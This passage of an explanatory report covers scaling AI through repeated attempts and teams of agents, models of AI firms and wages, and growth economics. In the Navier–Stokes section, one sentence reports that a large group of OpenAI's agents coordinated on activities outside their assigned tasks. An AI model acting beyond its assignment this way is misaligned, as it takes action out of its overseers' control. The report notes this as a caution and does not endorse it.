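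Bay and Yearick explain why. As the number of attempts grows, the vote settles on whatever answer the model gives most often. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30% of the time, one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, and various other wrong answers the rest of the time. A single attempt has a 30% chance of being right, but a vote among a thousand will almost certainly choose the wrong answer. Voting works well when the wrong answers are spread across many possibilities. If the right answer comes up only 20% of the time but no wrong answer reaches 5%, a large vote will choose the right one.

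In their data, at least one of the 256 attempts was right on 88% of the problems, but the most common answer was right on only 45%. After about 64 attempts, more votes changed little. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) found a similar gap. Doubling the attempts from eight to 16 raised the share of problems with at least one right answer from 60.3% to 68.9%, but the share on which the system selected a right answer stayed at about 38%.

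Picking the right attempt out of many can be hard. In *Performance Analysis of Repeated LLM Attempts at a Research-Level Mathematics Problem*, Naskręcki examined eleven attempts by a leading model at his own seven-step problem. Only one was right. Three others gave estimates that were between 6.4% and 6.8% too high, and two gave zero because of the same misunderstanding. Looking for agreement among the attempts would therefore have led to a wrong answer. Judging by confidence would not have helped, because the correct attempt gave its answer as "our best guess". Combining the ten failed attempts would not have been enough either, since together they fully worked out only four of the seven steps.

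The owner of many average machines may still need an exceptional person or machine to judge their work. OpenAI relied on human judgment in a similar way for First Proof, a set of research-level mathematics problems. According to OpenAI's *First Proof submissions*, people chose the best of a few attempts at some of the problems, and the company presented that one.

### More attempts or a better model?

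Whether copies of an average machine could make a great scientist's discoveries depends largely on whether an average mind has a small chance of making them or none. Nobody has been able to test this with a median-level AGI, but successive AI models allow a partial comparison.

In Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025), GPT-5 made 32 attempts at each of 290 very hard mathematics problems. It solved 29% of them on a single attempt and 46% at least once in 32 attempts. Each doubling of the number of attempts helped less than the one before, and Epoch AI expected the share solved at least once to level off below 50%. If every problem had been equally hard, with a 29% chance of being solved on each attempt, 32 attempts would have solved practically all of them.

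Epoch AI then chose ten of the unsolved problems and had GPT-5 try each another 100 times. GPT-5 solved none, though it might have solved some with more attempts. Epoch AI points out that if a problem takes ten steps and the model has a 50% chance of getting each one right, it needs 709 attempts to have a 50% chance of solving the problem at least once.

Pooling all available runs of all the models brought the total to 57%. Access to different information helped more than another round of attempts. ChatGPT Agent contributed most of what GPT-5 had missed, probably because it was the only model that could search the web.

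Training can also improve a model's first attempts while narrowing the range of problems it can solve. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) warns that a trained model may succeed more often on a single try yet solve fewer problems in 256 tries than it did before training. Developers who need one reliable attempt may therefore prefer a different model from those who plan to run many attempts at the same problem.

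Better models have since solved far more problems than repeated runs of weaker ones did. Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the same group of FrontierMath problems in June 2026 and 88% on a harder group called Tier 4, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that a few months earlier, ten runs of GPT-5.4 had together solved 38% of Tier 4, and all runs of every model up to then had together solved 42%.

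The comparison isn't exact, because Epoch AI had meanwhile addressed errors in 42% of the problems (*FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*). When an answer key is wrong, a correct answer is marked wrong no matter how many attempts a model makes. But the corrections are unlikely to explain the whole difference. Going from two attempts to 32 had raised GPT-5's total by only 11 percentage points.

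## Do many copies of an AI add up to an organisation?

An organisation divides work among its members, so thousands of AI copies that each attempt the same whole problem are more like a crowd. Copies that could divide the work well might accomplish together what none of them could alone. In *Organizing Intelligence*, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) use a theoretical model to ask how good the copies would have to be at working together, and what would then happen to firms and wages. The paper, from Google DeepMind, contains no new measurements of real firms.

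### Competence and coordination

The model gives every worker, human or machine, two kinds of ability. Competence is how well the worker does the tasks themselves, and coordination is how well it works with others. In the paper's main example, each member of a firm with *m* members produces

L × e^(1.75m/(1 + m)) × (1 + m)^(c − 1)

Here *L* is the firm's competence and *c* is the average coordination of its members. The middle factor is the benefit of dividing the work, which grows quickly in a small firm and then levels off. The last factor is the cost of dealing with more colleagues, and it lowers output whenever *c* is below 1. A firm reaches its best size when one more member would add as much cost as benefit, which happens at

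m = 1.75/(1 − c) − 1

With coordination of 0.75, the best firm size is six workers. This formula doesn't include competence, so six would still be best if workers were twice as competent, although a firm of any size would then produce twice as much.

Better coordination changes the size of firms far more than it changes productivity, as a few values show.

| Coordination | Best size | Output per worker at that size, if competence is 1 |
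| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.75 | 6 | 2.8 |
| 0.90 | 16.5 | 3.9 |
| 0.99 | 174 | 5.4 |
| 0.999 | 1,749 | 5.7 |

Between the first row and the last, the firm grows almost 300-fold while output per worker only doubles. When coordination is above 1, the firm has no best size, because each new worker helps the others more than it burdens them. Imas and colleagues call such workers supercooperative. The gains can still be slow. With coordination of 1.05, a firm of a million workers would produce only about twice as much per worker as a large firm with coordination of exactly 1.

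### Why a team can beat a better machine

The example economy has fourteen people. Six are coders, who score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and six are writers, with the opposite scores. A firm needs both skills, so the model measures competence by the harmonic mean of the two scores, which stays close to the lower one. A coder working alone has a competence of 2 ÷ (1/9 + 1/1) = 1.8, and so does a writer. A team with equal numbers of each averages 5 at both tasks, so its competence is 5.

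Six coders working without writers produce 5.0 units each, while a mixed team of six produces 13.8 units each. The coders' pay rises from 1.49 to 4.13 in the mixed team, although they code no better than before. Imas and colleagues call this effect mosaic intelligence. A machine that scored 4 at both tasks would be more than twice as competent as any of the fourteen people, but a mixed human team would still produce more than a firm of the machine's copies if both coordinated equally well.

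The other two people are coordinators. They score 1 at both tasks, so any test of individual skill would rank them last, but their coordination is 0.97 while everyone else's is 0.75. Adding a coordinator to a mixed team of six raises its output from 82.7 units to 91.0. A coordinator earns 2.41 in such a firm and would earn 0.70 working alone.

### Four kinds of machine

Imas and colleagues then let firms rent any number of copies of one AI at 1 per copy. People will work for anything above 0.25. Firms can sell in a huge market, where the price starts at 0.30 no matter how much human firms produce, or in a small niche market that is full at 200 units.

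The first machine has the average competence (1.69) and average coordination (0.78) of the fourteen people. Its copies work best in firms of about seven and produce about 4.9 units each, while people in mixed teams produce 13.0, so everyone keeps a job. But firms of machines can expand without limit, and their competition lowers the price by about a third. Specialists' wages fall from 4.15 to 2.90 and coordinators' from 2.41 to 1.30. Alex Imas concluded in a note announcing the work that AI will probably affect wages before it affects employment or the structure of markets.

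The second machine scores above 9 at both tasks but coordinates no better than the first. The best firm still has about seven copies. People still have work but earn a small fraction of their former pay. Specialists earn 0.39 serving the niche market, and coordinators earn 0.48 because they make teams of very capable machines more productive.

If a machine has modest skills and coordination above 1, a larger firm can always undercut a smaller one in the huge market, so production moves towards one giant AI firm. The niche market is too small for a giant, and human firms survive there alongside mixed ones. All the specialists keep their jobs, but some coordinators lose theirs because people no longer have to coordinate the machines.

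The fourth machine is superhuman at both the tasks and coordination, which is how Imas and colleagues define superintelligence. A giant AI firm again takes over the huge market, specialists still find work in the niche, and all the coordinators are unemployed. These results are for a machine that has only just crossed both thresholds, and the paper does not cover what happens to human jobs as it improves further.

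People can also lose their jobs either gradually or all at once. Imas and colleagues show this by raising the lowest acceptable human wage to 1, the cost of a copy. In one scenario, people and machines work in the same firm, and the number of specialists falls smoothly from 4.58 to zero as the machine's skills rise from 3 to about 3.3. (The model allows fractions of a worker.) In the other, people and machines work in separate firms, and the machine's skills stay at 4 while its coordination rises. All twelve specialists keep their jobs until coordination reaches about 0.85, when machine firms become cheaper and replace them all at once. The machines that replace them would be much worse at coding than a human coder and at writing than a human writer.

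### What the results depend on

Imas and colleagues describe their scenarios as outcomes of the model's assumptions, not forecasts, and call the formula for output "a little 'ad hoc'". The formula's numbers cannot describe real firms. It would require Walmart's 2.1 million workers to have a coordination value of about 0.999999, while the people in the example have a value of 0.78 and work in groups of seven. How well people coordinate depends on management, software and law as well as on the people themselves.

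The mild result for the first machine depends heavily on what "average" means, and the same formulas give very different wages under three definitions. The first machine's competence is the average of what people achieve alone, and specialists achieve little alone. A machine could instead match the average person at each task. It could also match a typical coder at coding and a typical writer at writing, which is closest to the Competent level on Morris and colleagues' scale.

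| What the machine matches | Its score at each task | Output per copy | Average human pay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The average person's competence alone | 1.69 | 4.9 | 2.7 |
| The average person at each task | 4.4 | 13.0 | About 1.0 |
| A typical specialist at each task | 9 | 26 | About 0.5 |

Average pay before AI was 3.9. So a machine that many people would call human-level could cut wages by about 30% or by almost 90%, without any improvement in coordination.

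People keep their jobs in the second scenario partly because a copy costs four times the lowest wage they will accept. The paper proves that if machines cost no more than that wage, and are better than every possible combination of people, all firms use only machines. If the cost of running an AI fell fourfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, a copy would cost no more than that wage after one year.

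Assuming a single type of machine also favours people. Human teams win because they combine different strengths, but an owner could do the same with machines by training some copies to code and others to write, or by renting models from several companies. However, the model may make large AI firms look too easy to build. Imas and colleagues acknowledge that regulation, rivalry between AI providers and shortages of computing power would probably prevent one firm from taking over a market. They also assume that a newcomer can replace any firm that charges more than its costs, so even the giant firm makes no profit in the model, though a real firm with no rivals surely would.

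### Do teams of agents beat one agent?

Copies of a model have some advantages over human colleagues. They can share all their notes and unfinished work, they interpret words in the same way, and they don't compete for promotion. Limited attention, lost information and conflicting interests might therefore hinder them much less than they hinder people. Imas and colleagues nevertheless think that current systems coordinate poorly, and that this helps explain why impressive AI has so far changed the economy so little.

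Their evidence comes from experiments with AI agents, models that can take a series of actions, such as running programs, to reach a goal. They cite Cemri and colleagues (2025), who found that groups of language models failed on 41% to 87% of tasks, depending on the system. Agents worked at cross purposes, lost information when they handed work over, and failed to check results properly. These failure rates alone don't show that teamwork is ineffective, because a single agent might have failed just as often.

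In a more direct comparison, Kim and Liu's group at Google Research tested 180 combinations of models, tasks and ways of organising agents (*Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, 2026). Teams did much better than single agents when parts of a task could be done at the same time, and worse when each step depended on the one before. According to Imas and colleagues, adding agents reduced performance by 39% to 70% on these step-by-step planning tasks, and uncoordinated groups multiplied errors up to 17-fold. A statistical model built from the results correctly predicted the best way to organise the agents for 87% of new tasks.

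*Language model teams as distributed systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern and explains it with the theory of networks of computers. Amdahl's law, which comes from that field, shows why some work gains little from a team. If a fifth of a job has to be done in sequence, even an unlimited number of agents can't finish it more than five times as fast as one agent.

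A team also uses more computing than one agent, and a single agent might do just as well with the same amount. A Stanford study by Tran and Kiela tested this with four models and two sets of multi-step reasoning problems. As The Decoder's *New Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents* reports, they compared one agent with five kinds of team, including chains and debates. With equal computing, the single agent was almost always best or tied for best. The most likely exception was a very long task, because models find it harder to pick out what matters as their input grows.

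Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, checked nine published studies and found that many had compared a whole team with one answer from one model. Against a model that answered several times and took a vote, or one with a similar budget, teams scored about four percentage points lower on average. In data from Choi and colleagues, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time. A vote among five agents was right 74.7% of the time, but only 71.5% after the same agents had debated.

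Debate can make a group of agents less accurate because they persuade each other of wrong answers as well as right ones. Suppose each round of debate corrects 20% of the agents who are wrong and misleads 10% of those who are right. Accuracy then moves towards 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.1), or 67%, so debate helps a group that starts at 50% but harms one that starts at 80%.

The advantage also depends on the model. In *WybeCoder* (2026), where models wrote programs along with proofs that the programs work, dividing the job among agents helped Gemini 3 but not GPT-5 or two versions of Claude 4.5.

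### When copies have something to tell each other

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that when identical agents have all read the same question, communication between them cannot add any information about the answer, although it may help by making them think for longer. Agents who know different things can gain information by communicating. Suppose three agents each hold a random number, either 0 or 1, and need to know whether the total is odd. Any two who pool their numbers can do no better than chance, but all three together can answer with certainty.

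Agents benefit from having different information only if they use it. In one of Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's experiments, each agent received only part of the evidence for a question with four possible answers. Even after debating, the agents scored below the 25% expected from guessing.

Communication between agents also uses tokens, and the total grows faster than the number of agents. If five agents each answer a question, read all the others' answers and then answer again, they use as many tokens as 20 independent answers (assuming that the question is as long as an answer). A hundred agents would use the same number of tokens as 5,150 independent answers. Fred Brooks described the same problem in human software teams.

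On long projects, agents have more to share because each finds out different things. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) gave agents a shared folder for their results but no set roles. On ARC-AGI-3, a test of solving unfamiliar problems, a team that could communicate solved as many problems as a group four times its size whose agents worked separately, and the advantage grew with team size. In another task, agents tried to write the smallest possible program for recognising handwritten digits. The best program from four separate agents took 3,160 bytes and the best human solution took 2,461, while a team of four communicating agents produced one of 1,957 bytes.

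Park and colleagues also found that separate agents could do better when computing power was short or when there was no clear measure of progress. An agent can see that another agent's program is 200 bytes shorter and copy it, but it would be much harder to tell which of two half-finished business plans was better.

### An organisation of 1,024 agents

The largest published experiment comes from Microsoft Research. In *Agensh*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) asked groups of agents to rebuild large pieces of software from scratch in six hours, without internet access. Every agent ran the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and received the same instructions, and none was in charge. They claimed parts of the job, exchanged messages, recorded what they learned in a shared log, and merged finished work into a common version.

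On the five hardest projects in the benchmark, one agent's program passed 19.3% of the tests on average. Eight agents reached 20.7%, 32 reached 26.5% and 128 reached 28.8%. For one project, a document converter called pandoc, the researchers went up to 1,024 agents:

| Agents working on pandoc | Tests passed |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 33.9% |
| 128 | 50.9% |
| 1,024 | 55.1% |

The larger groups also organised themselves in more elaborate ways. In a group of 32, several agents approved a piece of code, then withdrew their approval when another agent found a case where it failed. In a group of 128, agents began to choose reviewers with relevant experience and agreed on standard procedures, which others adopted. In a group of 1,024, some agents specialised in merging other agents' work, and an agent that needed a merge would contact several of them and use the first that replied.

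Nobody had assigned these roles, which is an advance on systems that depend on a single managing agent. But the returns were small. The 128 agents passed one and a half times as many tests as a single agent, or about 86 times fewer per agent. That comparison exaggerates the waste, since the remaining tests are presumably harder, but the last 896 agents on pandoc added only four percentage points. The experiment also gave every group the same amount of time, not the same amount of computing. A company short of time can therefore get a better program by using more agents, but one agent might have done as well with more time.

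In *The Dot and the Swarm* (Mollick, 2026), the management scholar Ethan Mollick writes that he was wrong to expect people to design these organisations, and that AI can learn to organise work too. Researchers at Harvard have tried a market instead of a team. The Kempner Institute's *Building an Economy of AI Minds* describes a system in which agents bid for the chance to act, earn or lose virtual money according to what they contribute, and gradually specialise. Someone still has to write the rules of the market, much as the Microsoft researchers wrote the instructions for working together.

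### Paying for speed

The philosopher Toby Ord has estimated how much a group of agents loses by working in parallel. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 475*, quotes his main results. Four agents needed about twice as many tokens in total as one agent to do equally well, but each wrote only half as many as the single agent, so the group could finish in half the time. Using ten times as many agents had the same effect as letting one agent think for three to five times as long.

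More generally, *n* agents were worth one agent doing n^λ times as much thinking, with λ between 0.48 and 0.68. This is consistent with Park and colleagues' result, because they compared agents that communicate with agents that work separately, whereas Ord compared a swarm with one agent that keeps going. A team can easily do better than separate agents but worse than one agent that keeps going, because a single agent never has to explain its work to another.

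Imas and colleagues treat λ as a measure of AI coordination. Its value would be below the critical value of 1, and below the 0.75 of an ordinary worker in their example. Their formula would then give a best size of two to five agents for an AI firm. This estimate is too pessimistic, as they partly recognise. Ord's exponent measures the amount of thinking rather than output, and it leaves out the benefit of finishing early, which is the main reason to use a swarm. Ord also suspects that a single agent would do worse than his curves imply once its reasoning no longer fits into its context window. If so, swarms would compare better on the largest problems.

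### The Navier–Stokes run

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that about 10,000 agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. In *Noam Brown*, an interview with the OpenAI researcher, Patel (2026) says the effort took 130 billion tokens over 88 hours. He compares this to a person thinking full-time for 4,000 years, which implies about 130,000 tokens per working day. If a person instead thought a million tokens per working day, the same total would take 520 years.

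Each agent wrote about 13 million tokens on average, or 41 a second. At that speed, a single agent would have needed a century to write as much as all 10,000 did, though it might have done the same work with fewer tokens. If Ord's figures held for such a large group, the 10,000 agents did the work of one agent thinking for 83 to 525 times as long, which would have taken between ten months and just over five years. Nobody knows whether they do, and Brown says that researchers lack good science on swarms of this size. He accepts that parallel work is less efficient, because no agent has the whole context to itself, but points out that nobody wants to wait three years for an answer.

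Brown gives little credit to the agents' organisation. Imas and colleagues cite him as attributing less than a tenth of recent breakthroughs to coordination between agents. Xu Chao's report of the interview for Wallstreetcn, a Chinese news site, ties the remark to the Navier–Stokes result in particular. In that report, Brown says the main reason for success was a very strong general model, and that using many agents contributed at most 10%. The agents did divide up the task and check one another's results, but Brown also mentions losses from duplicated work and communication.

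The figure is an expert's impression, not a measurement, and it's unclear what a tenth of a proof would be. If the alternative was to wait for years, the swarm was needed to get the result in 2026. But Brown's main point fits the evidence on repeated attempts, in which better models solved problems that weaker ones had not solved in any number of runs. On his account, 10,000 copies of a mediocre mathematician would have failed, however well organised they were.

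Coordination may still improve. Imas and colleagues report that when OpenAI trains agents together, they easily fall into a habit of working separately, so developers have not yet learned how well agents could cooperate. Developers also face commercial pressure to find out, since OpenAI began selling teams of agents as a product on 29 September 2026, according to Lin Qibei (2026) in InfoQ. Better cooperation would not always serve the owner, because a large group of OpenAI's agents has already coordinated on activities outside its assigned tasks.

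### Is intelligence itself social?

Some researchers expect organisation to matter far more than Brown does. In *Agentic AI and the Next Intelligence Explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) point to earlier major transitions in evolution and expect AI to develop in the same way, as a large and varied society of agents closely tied to people. They argue that intelligence has many dimensions and arises from relationships, so it can't be a single quantity that one mind accumulates. They call the common picture of a single machine that improves itself until it has godlike intelligence "almost certainly wrong in its most fundamental assumption".

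The network scientist Petter Holme admires their work but finds this argument hollow. In *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*, he objects that groups can become stupid as well as intelligent. In academic science, for example, each additional unit of effort yields less, so collective intelligence doesn't simply grow with group size. Holme suggests that these opposing effects may now be in balance. If so, an earlier surplus of collective intelligence would have produced the knowledge that went into AI, but neither people nor agents could get much further.

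He doesn't claim to know whether this is true. He mainly objects that both stories rest on an analogy with human society, and agents may soon be too unlike people for the analogy to help. He would rather pause and find out, and he warns against relying on promises from people with a financial interest in the answer.

The experiments partly support each side. Agents that share discoveries can solve problems that none of them solves alone, and large groups develop roles without being told to, as Evans and colleagues would expect. But the last several hundred agents on pandoc added little, which looks more like Holme's diminishing returns. The Navier–Stokes result counts against the idea that agents trained on human knowledge can get little further than people have. But if Brown is right about what produced it, the result is poor evidence for the power of societies of agents, because it came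 mostly from the ability of each agent.

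## What would an economy gain from unlimited ordinary workers, and from unlimited experts?

Growth models usually leave out how well agents cooperate. They treat each copy of an AI as an extra worker and estimate how much more the economy would produce and who would receive the extra output. The results depend heavily on what else grows along with the workforce.

### Ten times as many workers

In a standard model, output *Y* depends on capital *K* (buildings, machines and equipment), labour *L* and the level of technology *A*:

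Y = A × K^0.4 × L^0.6

The exponents are the shares of income that go to capital and labour, and a labour share of 0.6 is fairly typical of rich countries. If the number of workers rises tenfold and nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of 10^0.6, or about four. The extra workers add less than the original ones because all of them share the same offices, lorries and laboratories.

Suppose an economy produces $100 billion a year, of which workers earn $60 billion and the owners of capital earn $40 billion. Companies then add nine AI workers of ordinary ability for every human worker. Output rises to $398 billion, and 60% of it still goes to labour, but humans now do only a tenth of the work. They earn $24 billion between them, 60% less than before, so anyone who lives on wages alone is poorer. The owners of the AI workers receive $215 billion, and the owners of capital receive $159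 billion.

Wages would recover if investors put up more buildings and machines, which would be profitable because each one would be earning four times as much as before. Once capital had also grown tenfold, output would be ten times its original level and wages would be back where they started. A fixed supply of land would reduce the gain a little. If 5% of income went to landowners and 35% to the owners of capital, output would rise to 8.9 times its original level.

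The AI workforces that forecasters expect soon are much smaller. Li and Bye's highest estimate for the most capable models in 2027 is equivalent to 700 million full-time employees. If capital stayed the same, adding that many workers to a world labour force of about 3.6 billion would raise output by 11%, but only if the AI workers could do every job, including physical work such as bricklaying.

### When factories can make workers

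The larger effects come from being able to keep adding workers. In *Transformative AI*, a lecture at the Bank of England, Korinek (2026) divides economic history by what people could produce more of. Before the industrial revolution, populations could grow but the supply of land was fixed. Since then, labour has been the bottleneck, because companies can build as many machines as they can afford but can't produce more workers. AI and robots would let them produce more labour too.

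Investment would then stop running into diminishing returns. At present, a company that keeps buying machines eventually has nobody to operate them. If it can buy the operators as well, doubling both doubles output, and the economy can grow each year at the rate

g = s × v − δ

Here *s* is the share of output that people reinvest, *v* is the yearly output from each dollar's worth of machines (including AI workers) and *δ* is the share of machines that wear out each year. Suppose people reinvest a quarter of output and a fifth of machines wear out each year. The economy then grows by 30% a year if a machine produces twice its cost every year, but by only 5% if it produces just its cost. So growth could be very fast even without new ideas, but only if a factory can make the equivalent of a worker cheaply.

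New ideas could make growth accelerate. Suppose the stock of machines doubles in the first year, some of the machines do research, and technology improves with the square root of their number. After the first doubling, factories are 41% more productive, so the next doubling takes 0.71 years and the one after that takes half a year. If this pattern continued, an infinite number of doublings would take only 3.4 years. That can't happen, because the economy would run out of energy or materials first, but growth would keep speeding up until it hit a limit of that kind.

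In a 2021 report, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Tom Davidson, then at Open Philanthropy, defined explosive growth as growth in world output of more than 30% a year. For much of history, more people produced more ideas, and better ideas allowed the world to feed more people, so growth sped up. This stopped when people began having fewer children as they grew richer. AI could restore the old pattern, because companies could turn extra output into more AI workers.

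In a 2023 review, *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu weighed nine objections to the idea that AI could cause explosive economic growth, including regulation, bottlenecks in production and the difficulty of making AI systems do what people want. They thought most were unlikely to be decisive. They concluded that explosive growth was plausible if AI could replace human labour in all kinds of work, but that nobody should be confident of it.

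Growth could also accelerate within AI research without new factories. If AI systems do all the research on making AI more efficient, doubling their efficiency doubles the research that the same chips can do. Progress speeds up if each doubling takes less than twice as much research as the last, and slows down if it takes more. Korinek's lecture draws on *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, a paper about such feedback loops that he published with Davidson, Basil Halperin and Tom Houlden in May 2026. He also separates the AI economy, which could grow very fast, from a human economy held back by its need for the "human touch". Computing could therefore boom while hospitals and schools change much more slowly.

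Projections for the next few years are more modest. Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future*, based on a September 2026 report by Korinek and others, models the United States up to 2030. Brown (2026) reports in *How AI might reshape the economy* that output in January 2030 would be $33.6 trillion without AI, $34.1 trillion in the modest scenario, $36.3 trillion in the substantial one and $44.4 trillion in the extreme one. The extreme scenario assumes that AI does nearly all knowledge work by itself and that companies adopt it quickly. Growth then reaches 15% a year (Bao Yilong, Wallstreetcn, 2026), half of Davidson's threshold.

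### The slow tasks

The most important objection to explosive growth is that some tasks would stay slow. Suppose a study takes 100 days, of which researchers spend 90 on analysis and writing and ten waiting for laboratory results. If AI makes the 90 days of desk work instant, the study still takes ten days. It can't become more than ten times faster, however good the AI is. In general, if a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times as fast, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

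1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)

When 90% of a job becomes ten times as fast, the whole job becomes only 5.3 times as fast. This is Amdahl's law, which also limits what a team of agents can gain by dividing up a job.

The formula assumes that nobody can do more of a fast task to make up for a slow one. A car factory can't replace missing engines with extra wheels, but an engineer can replace some crash tests with computer simulations. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, which is zero if the proportions are fixed and infinite if the inputs are interchangeable. The table shows what happens to total output when 90% of tasks become more productive and the other 10% don't change.

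| Elasticity of substitution | Output if the 90% become 10 times as productive | 1,000 times as productive | Infinitely productive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 (Amdahl's law) | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.67 | 6.8 | 61 | 100 |
| 1 | 7.9 | 501 | No limit |
| Infinite | 9.1 | 900 | No limit |

Unless inputs must be used in fixed proportions, the elasticity of substitution matters little for a tenfold improvement. With a thousandfold improvement, the economy could become ten times as large or hundreds of times as large, depending on the elasticity. Economists who agree about AI's abilities can therefore disagree greatly about growth.

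History so far suggests that the elasticity is low, as in the upper rows of the table. The economist Charles Jones notes in *AI and Our Economic Future* (2026) that a desktop computer now has 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, but productivity has not risen nearly as much. US growth has stayed at about 2% a year for 150 years. Jones still thinks that automating intelligence could well speed up growth, but he expects such "weak links" to slow the acceleration.

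Dario Amodei made a similar point about science in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He proposed thinking about the marginal returns to intelligence and asking of each task, "how much does being smarter help with this task, and on what timescale?" A biologist has to wait for cells to grow, however clever she is. A physicist can't work out by thought alone what a particle accelerator would show. Someone with an excellent design for a railway still needs steel, land and planning permission.

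Amodei nevertheless expects AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten years. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* disputes forecasts of this kind. By Amdahl's law, a tenfold speed-up requires cutting at least 90% of the time that research now takes. Faster thinking alone would save far less than that on a new drug, because most of the time goes on laboratory work and trials. Amodei's forecast therefore depends on AI changing the experiments themselves, for example by running more of them at once or by finding drugs so effective that a small trial can show they work.

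### What would human work be worth?

If AI and robots could eventually do every task, no task would have to stay slow. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) works out what would then happen to wages if computing power, or compute, kept growing. Companies could get any piece of work done either by a person or by a certain amount of compute.

Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if, without more of it, the economy can keep growing only when the price of that work rises without limit. His examples include producing food and energy, transporting goods and advancing science. Supplementary work is valuable, but growth doesn't depend on having more of it. He suggests hospitality, crafts and perhaps academic economics as examples.

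Restrepo proves that companies would eventually automate all bottleneck work. If only people grew food, for example, the rest of the economy would expand while the harvest stayed the same. Food would become so expensive that using compute to grow it would be profitable. He therefore rejects the familiar argument that people and machines would each specialise in what they do relatively best. That specialisation can't last if growth requires ever more of what people produce but the number of people stays the same.

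In the simplest case, where all work is bottleneck work, output becomes

Y = A × (Q + H)

Here *Q* is the supply of compute, *H* is the compute it would take to replace all human workers, and *A* is what one unit of compute produces. In the earlier model, labour and capital were multiplied together, so adding machines made each worker more valuable. In this model they are added together, so a worker is worth the compute she saves. If replacing a translator for a day takes 50 hours on a chip that costs $3 an hour, no employer will pay her more than $150 a day. People who do supplementary work would earn even less than the cost of the compute that could replace them, since otherwise companies would automate their jobs too.

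Labour's share of income is at most *H* ÷ (*Q* + *H*), so it tends to zero as compute grows. Restrepo puts the world's computing capacity at about 10²¹ operations a second, and the human brain's at between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁸. On the lowest estimate for the brain, the world's computers have the capacity of a million people. They would need 8,000 times as much to match eight billion. That would take a little over seven years if capacity grew 3.4-fold a year, which is Epoch AI's estimate of growth in the chips' output. Labour's share would then be no more than half, and less than four years later it would be no more than 1%. These estimates are very rough because nobody knows how much compute an AI needs to do what a brain does.

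Restrepo writes that if half of all workers stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but that in the world he describes "we would not be missed".

He also proves that workers' total wages would be higher than before AGI. Workers could always form a zone without AI and produce what they used to produce, so the rest of the economy would have to offer them at least as much to stay. But the proof applies only to workers as a group, and only if compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. If workers in the zone also needed land and energy, they would have to outbid AI companies for them. In the example with nine machines per worker, wages fell by 60% because there was too little capital for all the workers and machines. Total wages are therefore guaranteed not to fall only if the supply of other resources can grow enough to meet demand.

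How painful the change would be depends on what limits automation. If compute is scarce, companies automate gradually and people have time to move to other tasks. If the limit is what AI can do, companies automate each task as soon as AI can do it. A worker's pay may rise while she can still do something that AI can't, then drop suddenly once AI can do all her tasks.

Restrepo also lets AI do research. If compute grows at a rate *g*, output grows at g × (1 + 1/β), where *β* measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. When *β* is 2, keeping up the same rate of progress takes four times as much research each time technology doubles. In that case, if compute grew by 20% a year, technology would improve by 10% a year and output would grow by 30%. By his equations, production workers' wages would rise with technology, so they would double about every seven years even as labour's share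 of income fell towards zero.

That rate meets Davidson's definition of explosive growth, but it never accelerates, because Restrepo assumes compute grows at a constant rate. The factories in the example double ever faster because a larger economy builds more machines and better technology makes each one cheaper. Restrepo says a growth explosion would require an exploding amount of compute. The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether the growth of computing power can keep speeding up.

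### Unlimited geniuses

Restrepo's model is about how much work machines can do, and gives no special role to exceptional ability. *Genius on Demand* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) instead compares routine workers, who apply existing knowledge, with geniuses, who can create new knowledge. For example, a junior doctor who makes the standard diagnosis is a routine worker, while a specialist who diagnoses a very unusual case is a genius.

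The model places all questions on a line from 0 to 1, with one known answer in the middle. A routine worker estimates other answers from the known one, and her estimates become less reliable as questions get further from it. Her answer to a question at distance *d* is worth 1 − *d*/*q*, so beyond distance *q* she does better not to answer. A genius can answer any question exactly, but the effort grows with the square of the distance, so the answer is worth 1 − *ηd*². AI geniuses work the same way but may be less efficient, with a higher *η*.

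The table shows what the answers are worth if *q* is 0.25 and *η* is 2 for human geniuses and 3 for AI geniuses.

| Distance from the known answer | Routine worker | Human genius | AI genius |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

Before AI, a manager with few geniuses sends them first to questions at a distance of about 0.25, the point where routine workers become useless. A genius is also better than a routine worker at 0.1, but by less. Nobody answers the most distant questions.

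When AI geniuses become available in unlimited numbers, the manager at first leaves the routine workers where they are. AI takes over the easier questions that human geniuses used to answer, along with many that nobody answered, and the human geniuses move to harder ones. Later the manager reorganises everything, and AI replaces the routine workers too. Human geniuses keep only the questions furthest from existing knowledge, where their advantage over AI is greatest.

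Without geniuses, the average value per question in this example is 0.25. Hiring more routine workers, even an unlimited number, can't raise it, because the company already has enough of them for every question they can answer. Unlimited AI geniuses would raise it to 0.75, so for work like this, unlimited experts would triple output.

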